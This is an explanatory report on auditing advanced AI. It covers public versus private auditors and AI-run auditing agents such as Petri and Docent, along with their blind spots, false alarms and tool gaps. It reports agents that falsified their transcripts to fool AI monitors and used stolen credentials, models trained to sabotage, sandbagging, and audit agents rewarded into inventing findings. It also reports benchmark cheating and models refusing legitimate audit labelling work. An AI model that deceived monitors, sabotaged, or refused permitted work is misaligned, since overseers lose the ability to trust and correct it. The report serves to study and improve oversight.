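Some critics would give the most sensitive work to the state. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. They propose deciding first how critical an audit is. This depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify safety, and how sensitive the information is. Only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised would they let companies choose their own auditors. The next step is to ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Applied to advanced AI, this gives the following division:

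| Type of audit | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security | Public bodies, or specialists they appoint | Severe, uncertain risks and sensitive information |
| Company governance | Private firms under public oversight | Established methods |
| Security | Mostly private firms under public oversight | Established methods, though some work is too sensitive |
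| Black-box benchmarks | Private firms under public oversight | Standard tests that reveal little confidential information |

In nuclear cybersecurity, an accident could be catastrophic, much of the information is restricted, and there are few operators. Public bodies therefore judge the evidence themselves and collect it with the operators' staff. Radio devices are much less dangerous and come in too many varieties for officials to test each one, so private parties do most of the work. Advanced AI is closer to the nuclear case because it has few developers, which makes direct inspection more practical.

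A state inspectorate for AI might need many technical specialists. They make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the agency assesses complex products directly. In life sciences, aviation and several other fields, public bodies learned from their access to companies, wrote clearer guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. State inspection of AI might likewise be most useful while auditing methods are unsettled.

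The nine cases show how governments divide auditing work. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the regimes perform, but assumed that a regime works when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. The cases are therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of results would be.

The main practical objection to public inspection is that governments lack technical staff. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people. In 2022, Raji and colleagues doubted that full public inspection was likely soon, and preferred accredited private auditors under a public board. They also noted that the FDA, despite its legal powers, had largely relied on companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical AI. Stein and colleagues suggest easing the shortage with joint teams of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. This would bring back some of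 the closeness to developers that worries Chiodo and Edwards, although a developer can't dismiss a government inspector.

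## The view that large AI systems must be audited with other AI systems

Even a government inspectorate with hundreds of specialists couldn't read everything that a large AI system writes. Albergotti notes in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (2026) that when METR investigated the hack by OpenAI's agents, the transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels. Three investigators who each read a novel a day would have needed about nine years. They had six days at OpenAI, so they used AI models to do most of the reading.

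In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic argues that people auditing without AI help may fall further behind as developers produce more models and each audit has more to cover. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill.

Anthropic also argues that an auditing agent can repeat an investigation any number of times without remembering what it found, whereas a person who has found a planted fault already knows the answer. These repeated runs let researchers measure whether a particular tool helps. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

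An automated audit can give different results from the same starting point, because models choose their words partly at random. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an experiment showing that results can also depend on the resources an agent receives, such as a codebase or sample transcripts of the model under investigation. Repeating an automated audit is roughly like repeating an opinion poll, and should give a similar average if the questions were recorded.

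These arguments apply to testing models and reading records, which are only part of an audit. Someone still has to interview staff and judge how a company makes decisions. *AI auditing AI*, a Route Fifty commentary by the public-policy scholar Alan Shark, recommends that people set the standards and interpret the results while AI does the large-scale checking.

### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is an AI model with tools and instructions to investigate another model, called the target. These instructions can be very open-ended. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent only that the target had a hidden behaviour and that the agent should identify it.

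Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses narrower briefs called seeds, which are short descriptions of scenarios, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, the auditing agent invents the user, writes the target's system prompt and then conducts the conversation.

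The agent investigates by calling tools. The main ones are:

- **Conversation.** The agent plays the user over many turns. In Petri it can also return to an earlier point and try a different message, which the target sees as the only one.
- **Prefilling.** The agent writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target has to continue from there. Many frontier models no longer allow this.
- **User sampling.** The agent has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The result can reveal what kinds of users appeared in the target's training.
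- **Training-data search.** The agent looks for training documents by meaning, so a search for "flattery" can find examples that never use the word.
- **Interpretability tools.** These read the target's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for example, separates that activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' design, the agent keeps a research log and a list of candidate faults. It looks for something odd, proposes an explanation and designs a conversation that should turn out differently if the explanation is wrong. One target was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The sparse autoencoder showed features for AI governance and regulation even on generic prompts, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the bias. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent had to cut its list to ten. The researchers counted the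 investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. A developer deciding what to fix would need a stricter standard.

Agents can have good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Another target grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

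In Petri, a second model, the judge, reads each finished conversation. It has 38 built-in dimensions to choose from, including sycophancy, and gives each a score from 1 to 10 with a written justification that cites particular messages. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker describing Transluce's work explains that people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, so the scoring instructions have to define it. For example, a judge that looks for "a lot of praise" rather than "praise the work doesn't deserve" will count a warm reply to an excellent essay as sycophantic.

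Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends using scores mainly to compare models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios invite the behaviour being measured.

Finally, a person reads the agent's report and some of the transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found this step essential. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and had an internal version of Petri examine them alongside two harmless models. The automated summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher identified the other two by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

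The judge had scored nearly all of the individual transcripts correctly, but the evidence disappeared when the system combined the scores. For example, if 10 of 2,100 transcripts show blatant sabotage and score 9 while the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.03, which nobody would notice.

### The main designs

Anthropic's 2025 work includes three agents, one of which can also run as a group.

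| Design | Starts with | Produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single investigator | An open question about one model | An explanation of what is wrong, with evidence | Clings to early ideas |
| Pooled investigators | The same question, put to many agents separately | Combined findings | Costs more, and the agents can make the same mistake |
| Test-writing agent | A description of one behaviour | A set of tests and a measured rate | Misses anything nobody thought to describe |
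| Breadth-first agent | Many scenarios | Many possibly worrying transcripts | Leaves people a lot to read |

A single investigator agent can go deep, but it may spend most of its time on the first plausible idea or lose track during a long investigation. Pooling results from separate runs helps because the runs often fixate on different ideas, and it roughly tripled the success rate in Anthropic's test. Pooling should help less when the obvious explanation is wrong, since most agents will then agree on it.

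The test-writing agent starts from a behaviour that someone has already named. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a later tool of this kind, Bloom, which first analyses the description of the behaviour and then writes scenarios and scoring instructions. Petri's auditing agent runs the scenarios, and its judge scores the results. Anthropic advises users to check a small sample by hand before running the full set, because a test can measure something other than what its user intended.

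An auditor can use the designs in sequence. A breadth-first agent might find a strange conversation, an investigator could work out the cause, and a test-writing agent could then measure how often such conversations happen.

### An invented example

Suppose a model flatters users who mention their job title and treats everyone else normally. An auditing agent is asked to find anything wrong with the model.

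The agent begins with ordinary conversations. It submits a weak business plan and gets sensible criticism, then asks the model whether it has any biases and gets a polite denial. The agent has found nothing so far because none of its invented users has mentioned a job.

The agent then tries user sampling, in which the target writes messages on a user's behalf. Of the target's 40 messages, 14 begin with something like "As a senior accountant", compared with 2 of 40 from a different model. This suggests that jobs played an unusual part in the target's training, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong.

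The agent now needs a test that doesn't depend on how anyone defines flattery. It puts an obvious arithmetic error into the business plan, submits the plan 50 times with each of several introductions, and counts the replies that point out the error.

| The user's introduction | Replies that mention the error |
|---|---|
| None | 46 of 50 |
| "I'm a dentist." | 12 of 50 |
| "I'm a warehouse supervisor." | 13 of 50 |
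| "I live in Leeds and keep bees." | 45 of 50 |
| "My sister is a dentist." | 44 of 50 |
| "I look after people's teeth for a living." | 41 of 50 |

The comparison between the dentist and the warehouse supervisor suggests that the model is unlikely to be deferring to high-status professions. The beekeeper case rules out a reaction to personal details in general, and the sister case shows that the job has to be the user's own. The model seems to react mainly to the job title, since a description of the same work has little effect, as the last row shows.

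If the agent can search the training data, it might find thousands of conversations in which users with job titles receive lavish praise. The developer would then know where the behaviour came from and what to remove. A person reviewing the report should read some of the conversations and repeat the test with a different document, in case something about this business plan produced the result.

The agent could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. If it had given every invented user a job, as a writer might to make characters realistic, it would have seen flattery everywhere and reported that the model flatters everyone. The developer might then have tested a correction on users without job titles and concluded that the correction had worked.

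Sheshadri and colleagues built a real model much like this one, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Their agent rarely found the fault through ordinary conversation. It usually found it when a helper model ran user sampling with many varied prompts, because the target repeatedly generated users who worked at Anthropic.

### The newest tools and who uses them

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The January 2026 version added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the agent rewrite implausible messages, so that targets are less likely to detect that they are being tested. In May, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

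Petri's most important outside user is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic, the institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and its red team now develops the tool with Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an extension that runs the model being audited inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with the product's own system prompt and tools. This reduces the risk of auditing a configuration that no customer uses.

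Other tools read existing records instead of talking to a model. Transluce's Docent answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and then groups the answers. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) used the tool to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored below its predecessor on a set of computing tasks. In under an hour, Docent found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts, against 29% for the older one. On tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 percentage points higher. An auditor who saw only the overall scores could have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less capable.

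Governments have also built their own tools. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a procedure for using the institute's open-source tool. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tools it has built to look for models cheating on its evaluations.

With a method from November 2026, an agent might need to do much less searching for the right prompt. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes retraining a limited part of the target on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled experiments, this brought out hidden behaviours even when the researchers didn't supply the context that triggers them. In the invented example, the flattery might have appeared without anyone mentioning a job. Researchers still have to compare the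 method with other auditing tools, and an auditor could use it only with permission to retrain the target.

### Shared blind spots

An auditing agent may overlook a fault because it has the same fault. For example, if the agent and the judge both rate heavy praise as polite, neither will report that the audited model flatters users.

METR may have encountered something like this. One of the models it used for analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was also used in the experiment that led to the hack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Albergotti describes one analysis agent that failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second agent assessed the first as possibly too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the attacking agents were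 plotting.

This is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it seems, because any model that reads a very long account from one side might come to accept that side's view, whoever trained it. To find out, someone would have to give the same transcripts to models from several developers. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether models go easy on others from the same company.

The usual way to reduce shared errors among AI auditors is to mix models from different developers. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used one auditing agent of its own and one from OpenAI, and had judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every transcript. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss a fraction *p* of faults and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss the same fault with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, both miss 4% of faults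 if their errors are independent, 12% if the correlation is one half, and 20% if they always miss the same faults. Independence is not a safe assumption, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Extra judges also can't score behaviour that the auditing agent never brought out.

A second judge also doesn't help if the record is false. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents in the OpenAI hack believed that a model would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They learned to make one command appear in the record while running another. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Auditors who rely on AI readers therefore need logs that the audited system can't edit.

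### Tools built by the target's developer

Anthropic designed Petri and uses it to evaluate its own models. The company gave neutrality as a reason for handing the project to Meridian Labs, and anyone can inspect or change the code.

That answers part of the objection, but a new maintainer inherits the previous one's choices. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the first version's seeds focused on opportunities for dramatic sabotage, so agents that relied on the results missed ordinary faults. The software also needs a model to run, and the examples in Meridian Labs' documentation use Claude as both auditing agent and judge. Users can substitute other models, but the most capable ones all come from companies that auditors might want to examine.

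This gives developers some control over the audit even when they don't intend it. METR needed OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. When Hall and Thompson tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditing agents, both models refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have solved the problem, but an auditor with a deadline may have to ask the developer for help.

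### False alarms

An agent told to find faults may report some that don't exist. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded agents for conversations that a judge found concerning, and then for identifying a planted fault. Both rewards backfired, because the agents learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they hadn't established.

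Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. They also left half of the training targets without planted faults, so that an agent couldn't do well by always reporting one. False alarms stayed rare, and the best agents began to run controlled comparisons instead of pressing the target to admit a fault. An auditing firm could apply the same idea by regularly giving its agents models it believes are sound.

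Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when faults are rare. In Hall and Thompson's tests, the strongest models caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its ability, but wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, an AI auditor with those rates would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than one in sixty of its warnings would be real. People who read only the flagged transcripts would have about 95% less to read, but they would miss 20 cases.

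Hall and Thompson conclude that such agents are much better at estimating how common a behaviour is than at catching every instance. An auditor who knows an agent's catch rate and false-alarm rate can correct its estimate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of transcripts flagged, then dividing by the difference between the two rates. If an agent with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 11% of transcripts, the true share is (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 8%. The correction is unreliable for very rare behaviour, because even a tiny error in the estimated false-alarm rate can exceed the true share.

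### People may stop checking

Reviewers who have seen an agent get many things right may stop checking its work closely, and they may also lack the time to do so. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the OpenAI hack, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI analysis. METR warned that its agents might have made errors that nobody caught, and that the agents' biases had probably influenced the investigators' impressions.

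Citations in a judge's report make checking faster because a reviewer can go straight to the relevant message. But a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts will find the agent's false alarms and not the faults it missed, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 300 of these and find no faults, up to about 1% of all unflagged transcripts could still contain one. In the sandbagging example, that would be nearly 950 transcripts.

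An easier check is to slip transcripts with known faults in among the real ones, as airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images their screeners examine. The auditor can then measure how many the agent misses and see whether the people reviewing its work are still paying attention.

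## Whether auditors have the tools they need

Auditing agents are among the newest tools available to auditors. The largest study of earlier tools is *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), for which Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They count software, databases and even checklists as tools. The catalogue grew out of a Mozilla Foundation project run by Deborah Raji, who also led the review, discussed earlier, of audits in other industries, so the two works aren't fully independent evidence.

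### How the researchers worked

The researchers started with 148 tools. They knew 79 from their own work and took the rest from academic papers, earlier surveys of toolkits and the interviews. They then ran English-language Google searches for each kind of tool, and stopped when two consecutive pages of 30 results mentioned no specific audit tool. They searched hardest for the kinds they had found fewest of, so a low count probably doesn't reflect a lack of searching.

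The search ended in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers also tried non-English search engines such as Baidu and added words such as "African" to their queries, but found nothing more. They think they probably missed non-Western tools.

The researchers asked nearly all the interviewees a core set of questions about which tools they used, what went wrong and what they wished they had. They sorted the answers into the same seven stages of audit work they used to classify the tools. The interviewees included journalists, government auditors, and staff of startups, large technology companies and civil-society groups, mostly in Western countries. A sample of 35 people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Much of what they described also concerned online platforms, not language models.

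### The seven stages

The paper's table and text give slightly different counts. The counts below come from the text and add up to 412 instead of 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.

| Stage | Tools | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 43 | Find systems and harms worth investigating | AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms |
| Standards | 184 | Decide what to judge a system against | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
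| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Give auditors controlled access to a company's data or models | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection | 42 | Gather evidence without the company's help | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Performance analysis | 116 | Measure or explain what a system does | OpenAI's Evals |
| Audit communication | 2 | Present results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which displays datasets |
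| Advocacy | 13 | Help people act on the results | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

There are 150 times as many tools for setting standards or measuring performance as there are for communicating audit results. The two communication tools both visualize datasets, so neither would help an auditor much with writing up a finding.

The count for standards also overstates what auditors can use. It includes 75 statements of principles, and only 8% of the standards tools come with code or data. The performance tools are more practical but cover a narrow range. Many measure fairness by a few technical definitions or are meant to explain a model's decisions, and only two support qualitative analysis.

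### What practitioners lacked

A lack of dependable data was one of the most frequent complaints. Reddit had started charging for automated access to its data, and Twitter's new prices were far more than most auditors could afford. Platforms that did grant access often wanted to know in advance what the auditor planned to test, which could compromise the study. Companies also left out details such as how they had sampled the data or which version of a model it came from.

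Auditors who got the data still had to make sense of it. A government auditor said that working out what the tables and columns meant was 90% of the work. The researchers found no tool designed for this.

Auditors can instead collect data themselves. A journalist described building custom scrapers (programs that read web pages and save their contents) for almost every investigation. The scrapers "break all the time" and take a huge amount of work to maintain. Scraping can also violate a platform's terms of service, and some auditors feared prosecution under American anti-hacking law. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

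The same journalist still preferred to work from outside, because inside access could be "a trap". A visitor sees only a little of what goes on, while a system's outputs are what affect people's lives. This argument is good where the harm reaches the public. Bertrand and Mullainathan could show that employers treated identical résumés differently without seeing the employers' files. But a journalist studying Claude's answers could not have found the vulnerabilities METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

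Practitioners had plenty of standards but were still unsure what to audit for. Some found the checklists too vague, while others found them too focused on fairness. One person at a large technology company wanted regulators to write rules in three tiers: a legal minimum, more precise ways to comply with it, and a set of ideal practices for the most ambitious companies.

The tools for finding harms mostly recorded past incidents, often from second-hand reports. Few helped auditors work with affected people before something went wrong.

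Many auditors also kept rebuilding tools that already existed in some form, often because the free versions couldn't handle data on millions of users a day. One internal auditor gave a different reason, which was that whoever builds the testing infrastructure has more power inside the company because nobody can easily get a second result elsewhere. Better shared tools would therefore not end all the rebuilding, and someone would have to maintain them. One participant suggested giving tools expiry dates.

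### Later interviews are smaller

Later interview studies of people who evaluate general-purpose models all appear to be smaller than this one. The largest is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), with 22 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Its interviewers read participants' published papers and datasets beforehand and asked about particular decisions, so that people would be less likely to describe an idealised version of their work.

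Other studies cover related jobs. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on 19 people who build products on top of existing models, and *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on 17 people who do red-team work. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports what 12 practitioners found hard about using public instruments for measuring harms such as stereotyping. RUSI (2026), a British security research institute, consulted 39 experts, but its workshops were about the risks of giving outsiders access to models.

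*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a follow-up by Ojewale, repeats the earlier conclusions from interviews with 35 practitioners and a catalogue of more than 400 tools. It seems to rest on the same research, so it does not independently confirm those conclusions.

Nobody seems to have asked a comparable number of frontier model auditors the same questions. The evidence that newer tools meet auditors' needs comes mostly from demonstrations by the tools' builders and users.

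### Software for running tests

Testing a chatbot can be as simple as sending it questions and marking the answers. Testing an agent requires a more complex setup, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides into four parts. The benchmark supplies the tasks and their solutions. The model selects the agent's actions. The scaffold gives the model its tools, prompts and feedback. The harness connects these parts. It runs the agent in an isolated environment, records every step, stops the run at a set limit and has the result graded.

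Inspect AI, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, can serve as the harness. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) used it to run Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each agent worked on an isolated Linux machine, where it could run commands and write Python. With ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the evaluation could have produced up to a billion tokens.

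They didn't have to write the test, because a public collection already had a version of Cybench for Inspect. An auditor can run the same version on the next model. This removes much of the rebuilding that the earlier practitioners complained about, at least for standard tests.

Tools for attacking models were in worse shape in 2025. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), most were research code that was not regularly maintained or designed for large-scale use. Petri is a partial exception because it now has a nonprofit maintainer.

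Newcomers also have some official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The network expects these to be among the first tests that new third-party evaluators run. The document fills part of the gap in standards by covering how to run a test, but it can't determine how good a result has to be before a model counts as safe.

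### Systems for reading transcripts

A test score can be too high or too low. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports eight cases in which agents found the correct answers online, in a copy of the test's dataset or in a published paper. These cases would have counted as successes based on the scores alone. The researchers found them by running Docent over the agents' logs and checked a sample of its warnings by hand.

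In the Cybench example, the scores were suspiciously low. Dubois and colleagues read some of the failed attempts and found that agents were refusing steps they considered "too dangerous", or giving up halfway. To see how common this was, they searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found only a few cases, because different models word their refusals differently and some refusals contained none of the search terms. They concluded that they needed a way to recognise refusals by their meaning.

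Inspect Scout, the software they used, lets an auditor build such a detector with a language model and run it over a whole archive. Dubois and colleagues recommend first reading a sample of transcripts by hand, including successes that took surprisingly few steps (the agent may have found a shortcut) and failures on tasks easier than ones the model had solved. Auditors who rush this stage can miss problems. In one well-known safety test, researchers realised only later that the error messages included a folder name, "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test.

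When a single run fills hundreds of pages, even finding the right passage is difficult. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts the whole run on one timeline. The auditor first lists the categories of activity that matter for that kind of test. The software extracts recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used at each step, and language models label what the agent was doing. Each label links to the passage it came from.

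They tried it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The agent delegated work to 79 sub-agents, and together they generated nearly 13 million tokens. The sub-agents produced 89% of these, which someone reading only the main agent's output would have missed. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing, but little sign of sustained hypothesis-forming. A reader of the finished paper might not have noticed this.

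This was one run, and the labels may be wrong. The labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked each one to do, which may differ from what it did. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that the auditor has to choose a judge model, its instructions and the unit it labels, and that a series of reasonable choices can lead to a finding nobody else can reproduce. Transect records these choices and can put the same question to several judge models, but showing that the choices are right requires something like an expert's verdict.

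These systems are the best help so far for the auditor who spent 90% of the work on understanding the data. They can read only logs that somebody kept and handed over, so they can't help an auditor who has no data.

### Interpretability tools

Some faults leave no trace in a transcript, so auditors may want to look at a model's internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains how researchers build a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into features. They record a finished model's activity on a large amount of text, then train the autoencoder, a small second network, on the recordings. Another language model usually describes each feature. Training an autoencoder for a frontier model can take billions of recordings, and some features never become active.

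The raw output is far too much for an auditor to read. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their target model on 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 strongest features at every token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then filtered out features that seemed to concern only grammar or formatting, and dropped positions where the remaining features didn't form a coherent group. The auditing agent saw only what was left, so the filter could have hidden a sign of the fault that looked like formatting.

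A newer method lets the auditor ask questions in plain English. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's internal activity as part of its input and answer questions about it, such as whether that model is withholding something from the user. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that their oracles could handle kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on, and matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on tests designed for auditing.

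This is convenient, but the auditor gets a fluent answer from a second model that may itself be mistaken. Other researchers have had practical trouble with oracles. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which proposes a method that needs no such training, cites a March 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

The practitioners in the 2024 study would probably have been cautious about both methods. They already doubted the validity of popular explanation tools. The most widely used of these, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, and the researchers warned that it is easy to misuse. Both newer methods also need access to the model's internal activity, which few auditors have.

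### Drawing out a model's full ability

An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack has to find the best the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the test was bad. Elicitation wasn't among the main gaps that practitioners reported in 2024, perhaps because someone auditing a hiring tool wants to know how it normally behaves.

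Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. One of its measures counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused this measure to understate frontier agents' ability by nearly 50%.

Small faults can have an effect that large because the measure compounds them across attempts. If a simulated customer gives wrong information in one attempt out of ten, a perfect agent would pass all five attempts with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. A reader might conclude that the agent is unreliable, even though the test caused every failure.

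Evaluators have several ways to get closer to a model's real ability:

- **Fix the environment.** On some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying missing tools often raised performance by over 10%.
- **Fix the grading.** A scoring bug in one set of software tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability by 16%. Overly strict marking in another test understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%.
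- **Allow more work.** Agents on cybersecurity tasks kept improving as evaluators gave them more tokens, with roughly the same gain for each tenfold increase.
- **Remove the refusals.** Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't decline harmful requests, or let the evaluator retrain the model on the task. Brundage and colleagues include both in the access they want for auditors.

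The result on token budgets means that an auditor may never find the limit of a model's performance. If performance rises steadily over several tenfold increases in budget, a test at one budget shows only what the model can do at that budget, and an attacker may have more money than the auditor. A careful auditor would therefore report the budget and how performance changed as it increased.

Only the first three methods are open to any evaluator with enough money. The fourth depends on the developer.

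### Finding harms and reporting results

The stages that lacked tools in 2023 have received some attention since. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system in which ordinary users look for harmful outputs from generative AI, discuss them and file reports, which other people then check. The researchers showed the results to professionals who evaluate generative AI. The system is close to what the earlier interviewees wanted, but it works best for harms that users can recognise on the screen. Users are unlikely to notice, for example, that a model is sabotaging its developer's research.

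*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the coverage of AI's harms in current research as spotty. Language is one reason measurement remains uneven. When Ojewale and others built tests in six languages for the follow-up study, they found that models that seemed capable in one language could be fragile in another, which an auditor who tested only in English would have missed.

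To help auditors communicate their findings, *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist of what an audit report should disclose, including who the auditors were, how they were selected, what tools they had and whether the audited company had paid them before. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses the related difficulty of comparing results that different people report in different formats. Its developers consulted ten people, mainly in North America. Both would make reports easier to read if auditors adopted them and were free to publish the information they call for.

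New standards tools also keep appearing. In October 2026, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gained a dataset that links duties under the European Union's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect to see, along with warning signs. Interviewees had asked for this kind of translation from law to practice, though the dataset is an early release from an independent project, not official guidance. A tool added in November measures differences in approval rates between groups in a spreadsheet, which auditors could already do in 2023.

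### How each view reads this evidence

Auditors can now run difficult tests on shared software and search the transcripts for things that scores don't show, which should encourage people who think outside auditors can succeed if they have access and standards. But auditors often can't connect that software to the model they most need to examine. Only 12 tools in the 2023 catalogue gave auditors controlled access to data or models, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) still leaves the development of such tools to future work. This suggests that the main shortage is now in access tools rather than measurement software.

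For-profit companies built nine of those 12 tools, which may concern critics who question auditors' independence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the reports that developers publish with new models. The developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, and some of the few outside evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines twelve African projects and three international testing exercises, and finds that they let more people take part without giving them much authority. It recommends, among other things, giving evaluators computing power and model access that they control, instead of credits that run out.

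Inspect counts against the strongest version of this criticism, since a public body built it and anyone can use it without a developer's permission.

The failed keyword search is the strongest evidence for the view that only AI can audit AI. Simple software couldn't count refusals, and nobody has time to read 13 million tokens for every run. Language models might also take over some of the tedious work that practitioners described, such as cleaning data and repairing broken scrapers. There is still little direct evidence of how well auditors work with such help. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gave practitioners one AI tool to write test scenarios, another to flag failures and a third to draft reports, but it had only four participants, all working at or with the same e-commerce platform. The larger demonstrations, by Dubois and colleagues and the team behind the agent leaderboard,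 relied on people to read samples and catch the software's mistakes.

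## Whether there are enough auditors with the right skills and time

Even the best of these tools need someone to decide what to look for and check the answers by hand. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT, was the first thorough attempt to count the people who do this work.

The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some involvement in AI auditing, including academics, campaigners and regulators. They held ten interviews with leading figures, wrote a survey based partly on what they heard, and sent it to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. They included 12 internal auditors, 16 contracted auditors and 11 third-party auditors, so at least 17 chose none of these labels.

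If the respondents were typical of the list, about 160 of the 438 people on it had audited an AI system. The real number may be lower, since people who do audits are more likely to answer a survey about them. These auditors had worked in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and social media, so the count is weak evidence of how many people could examine a frontier model today.

Some methods and tools were becoming common among these auditors, but the field had few widely adopted standards. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Without a standard or a licence, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and customers have little way to tell which auditors are good. The researchers recommended that someone formally evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

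### What happened when New York required audits

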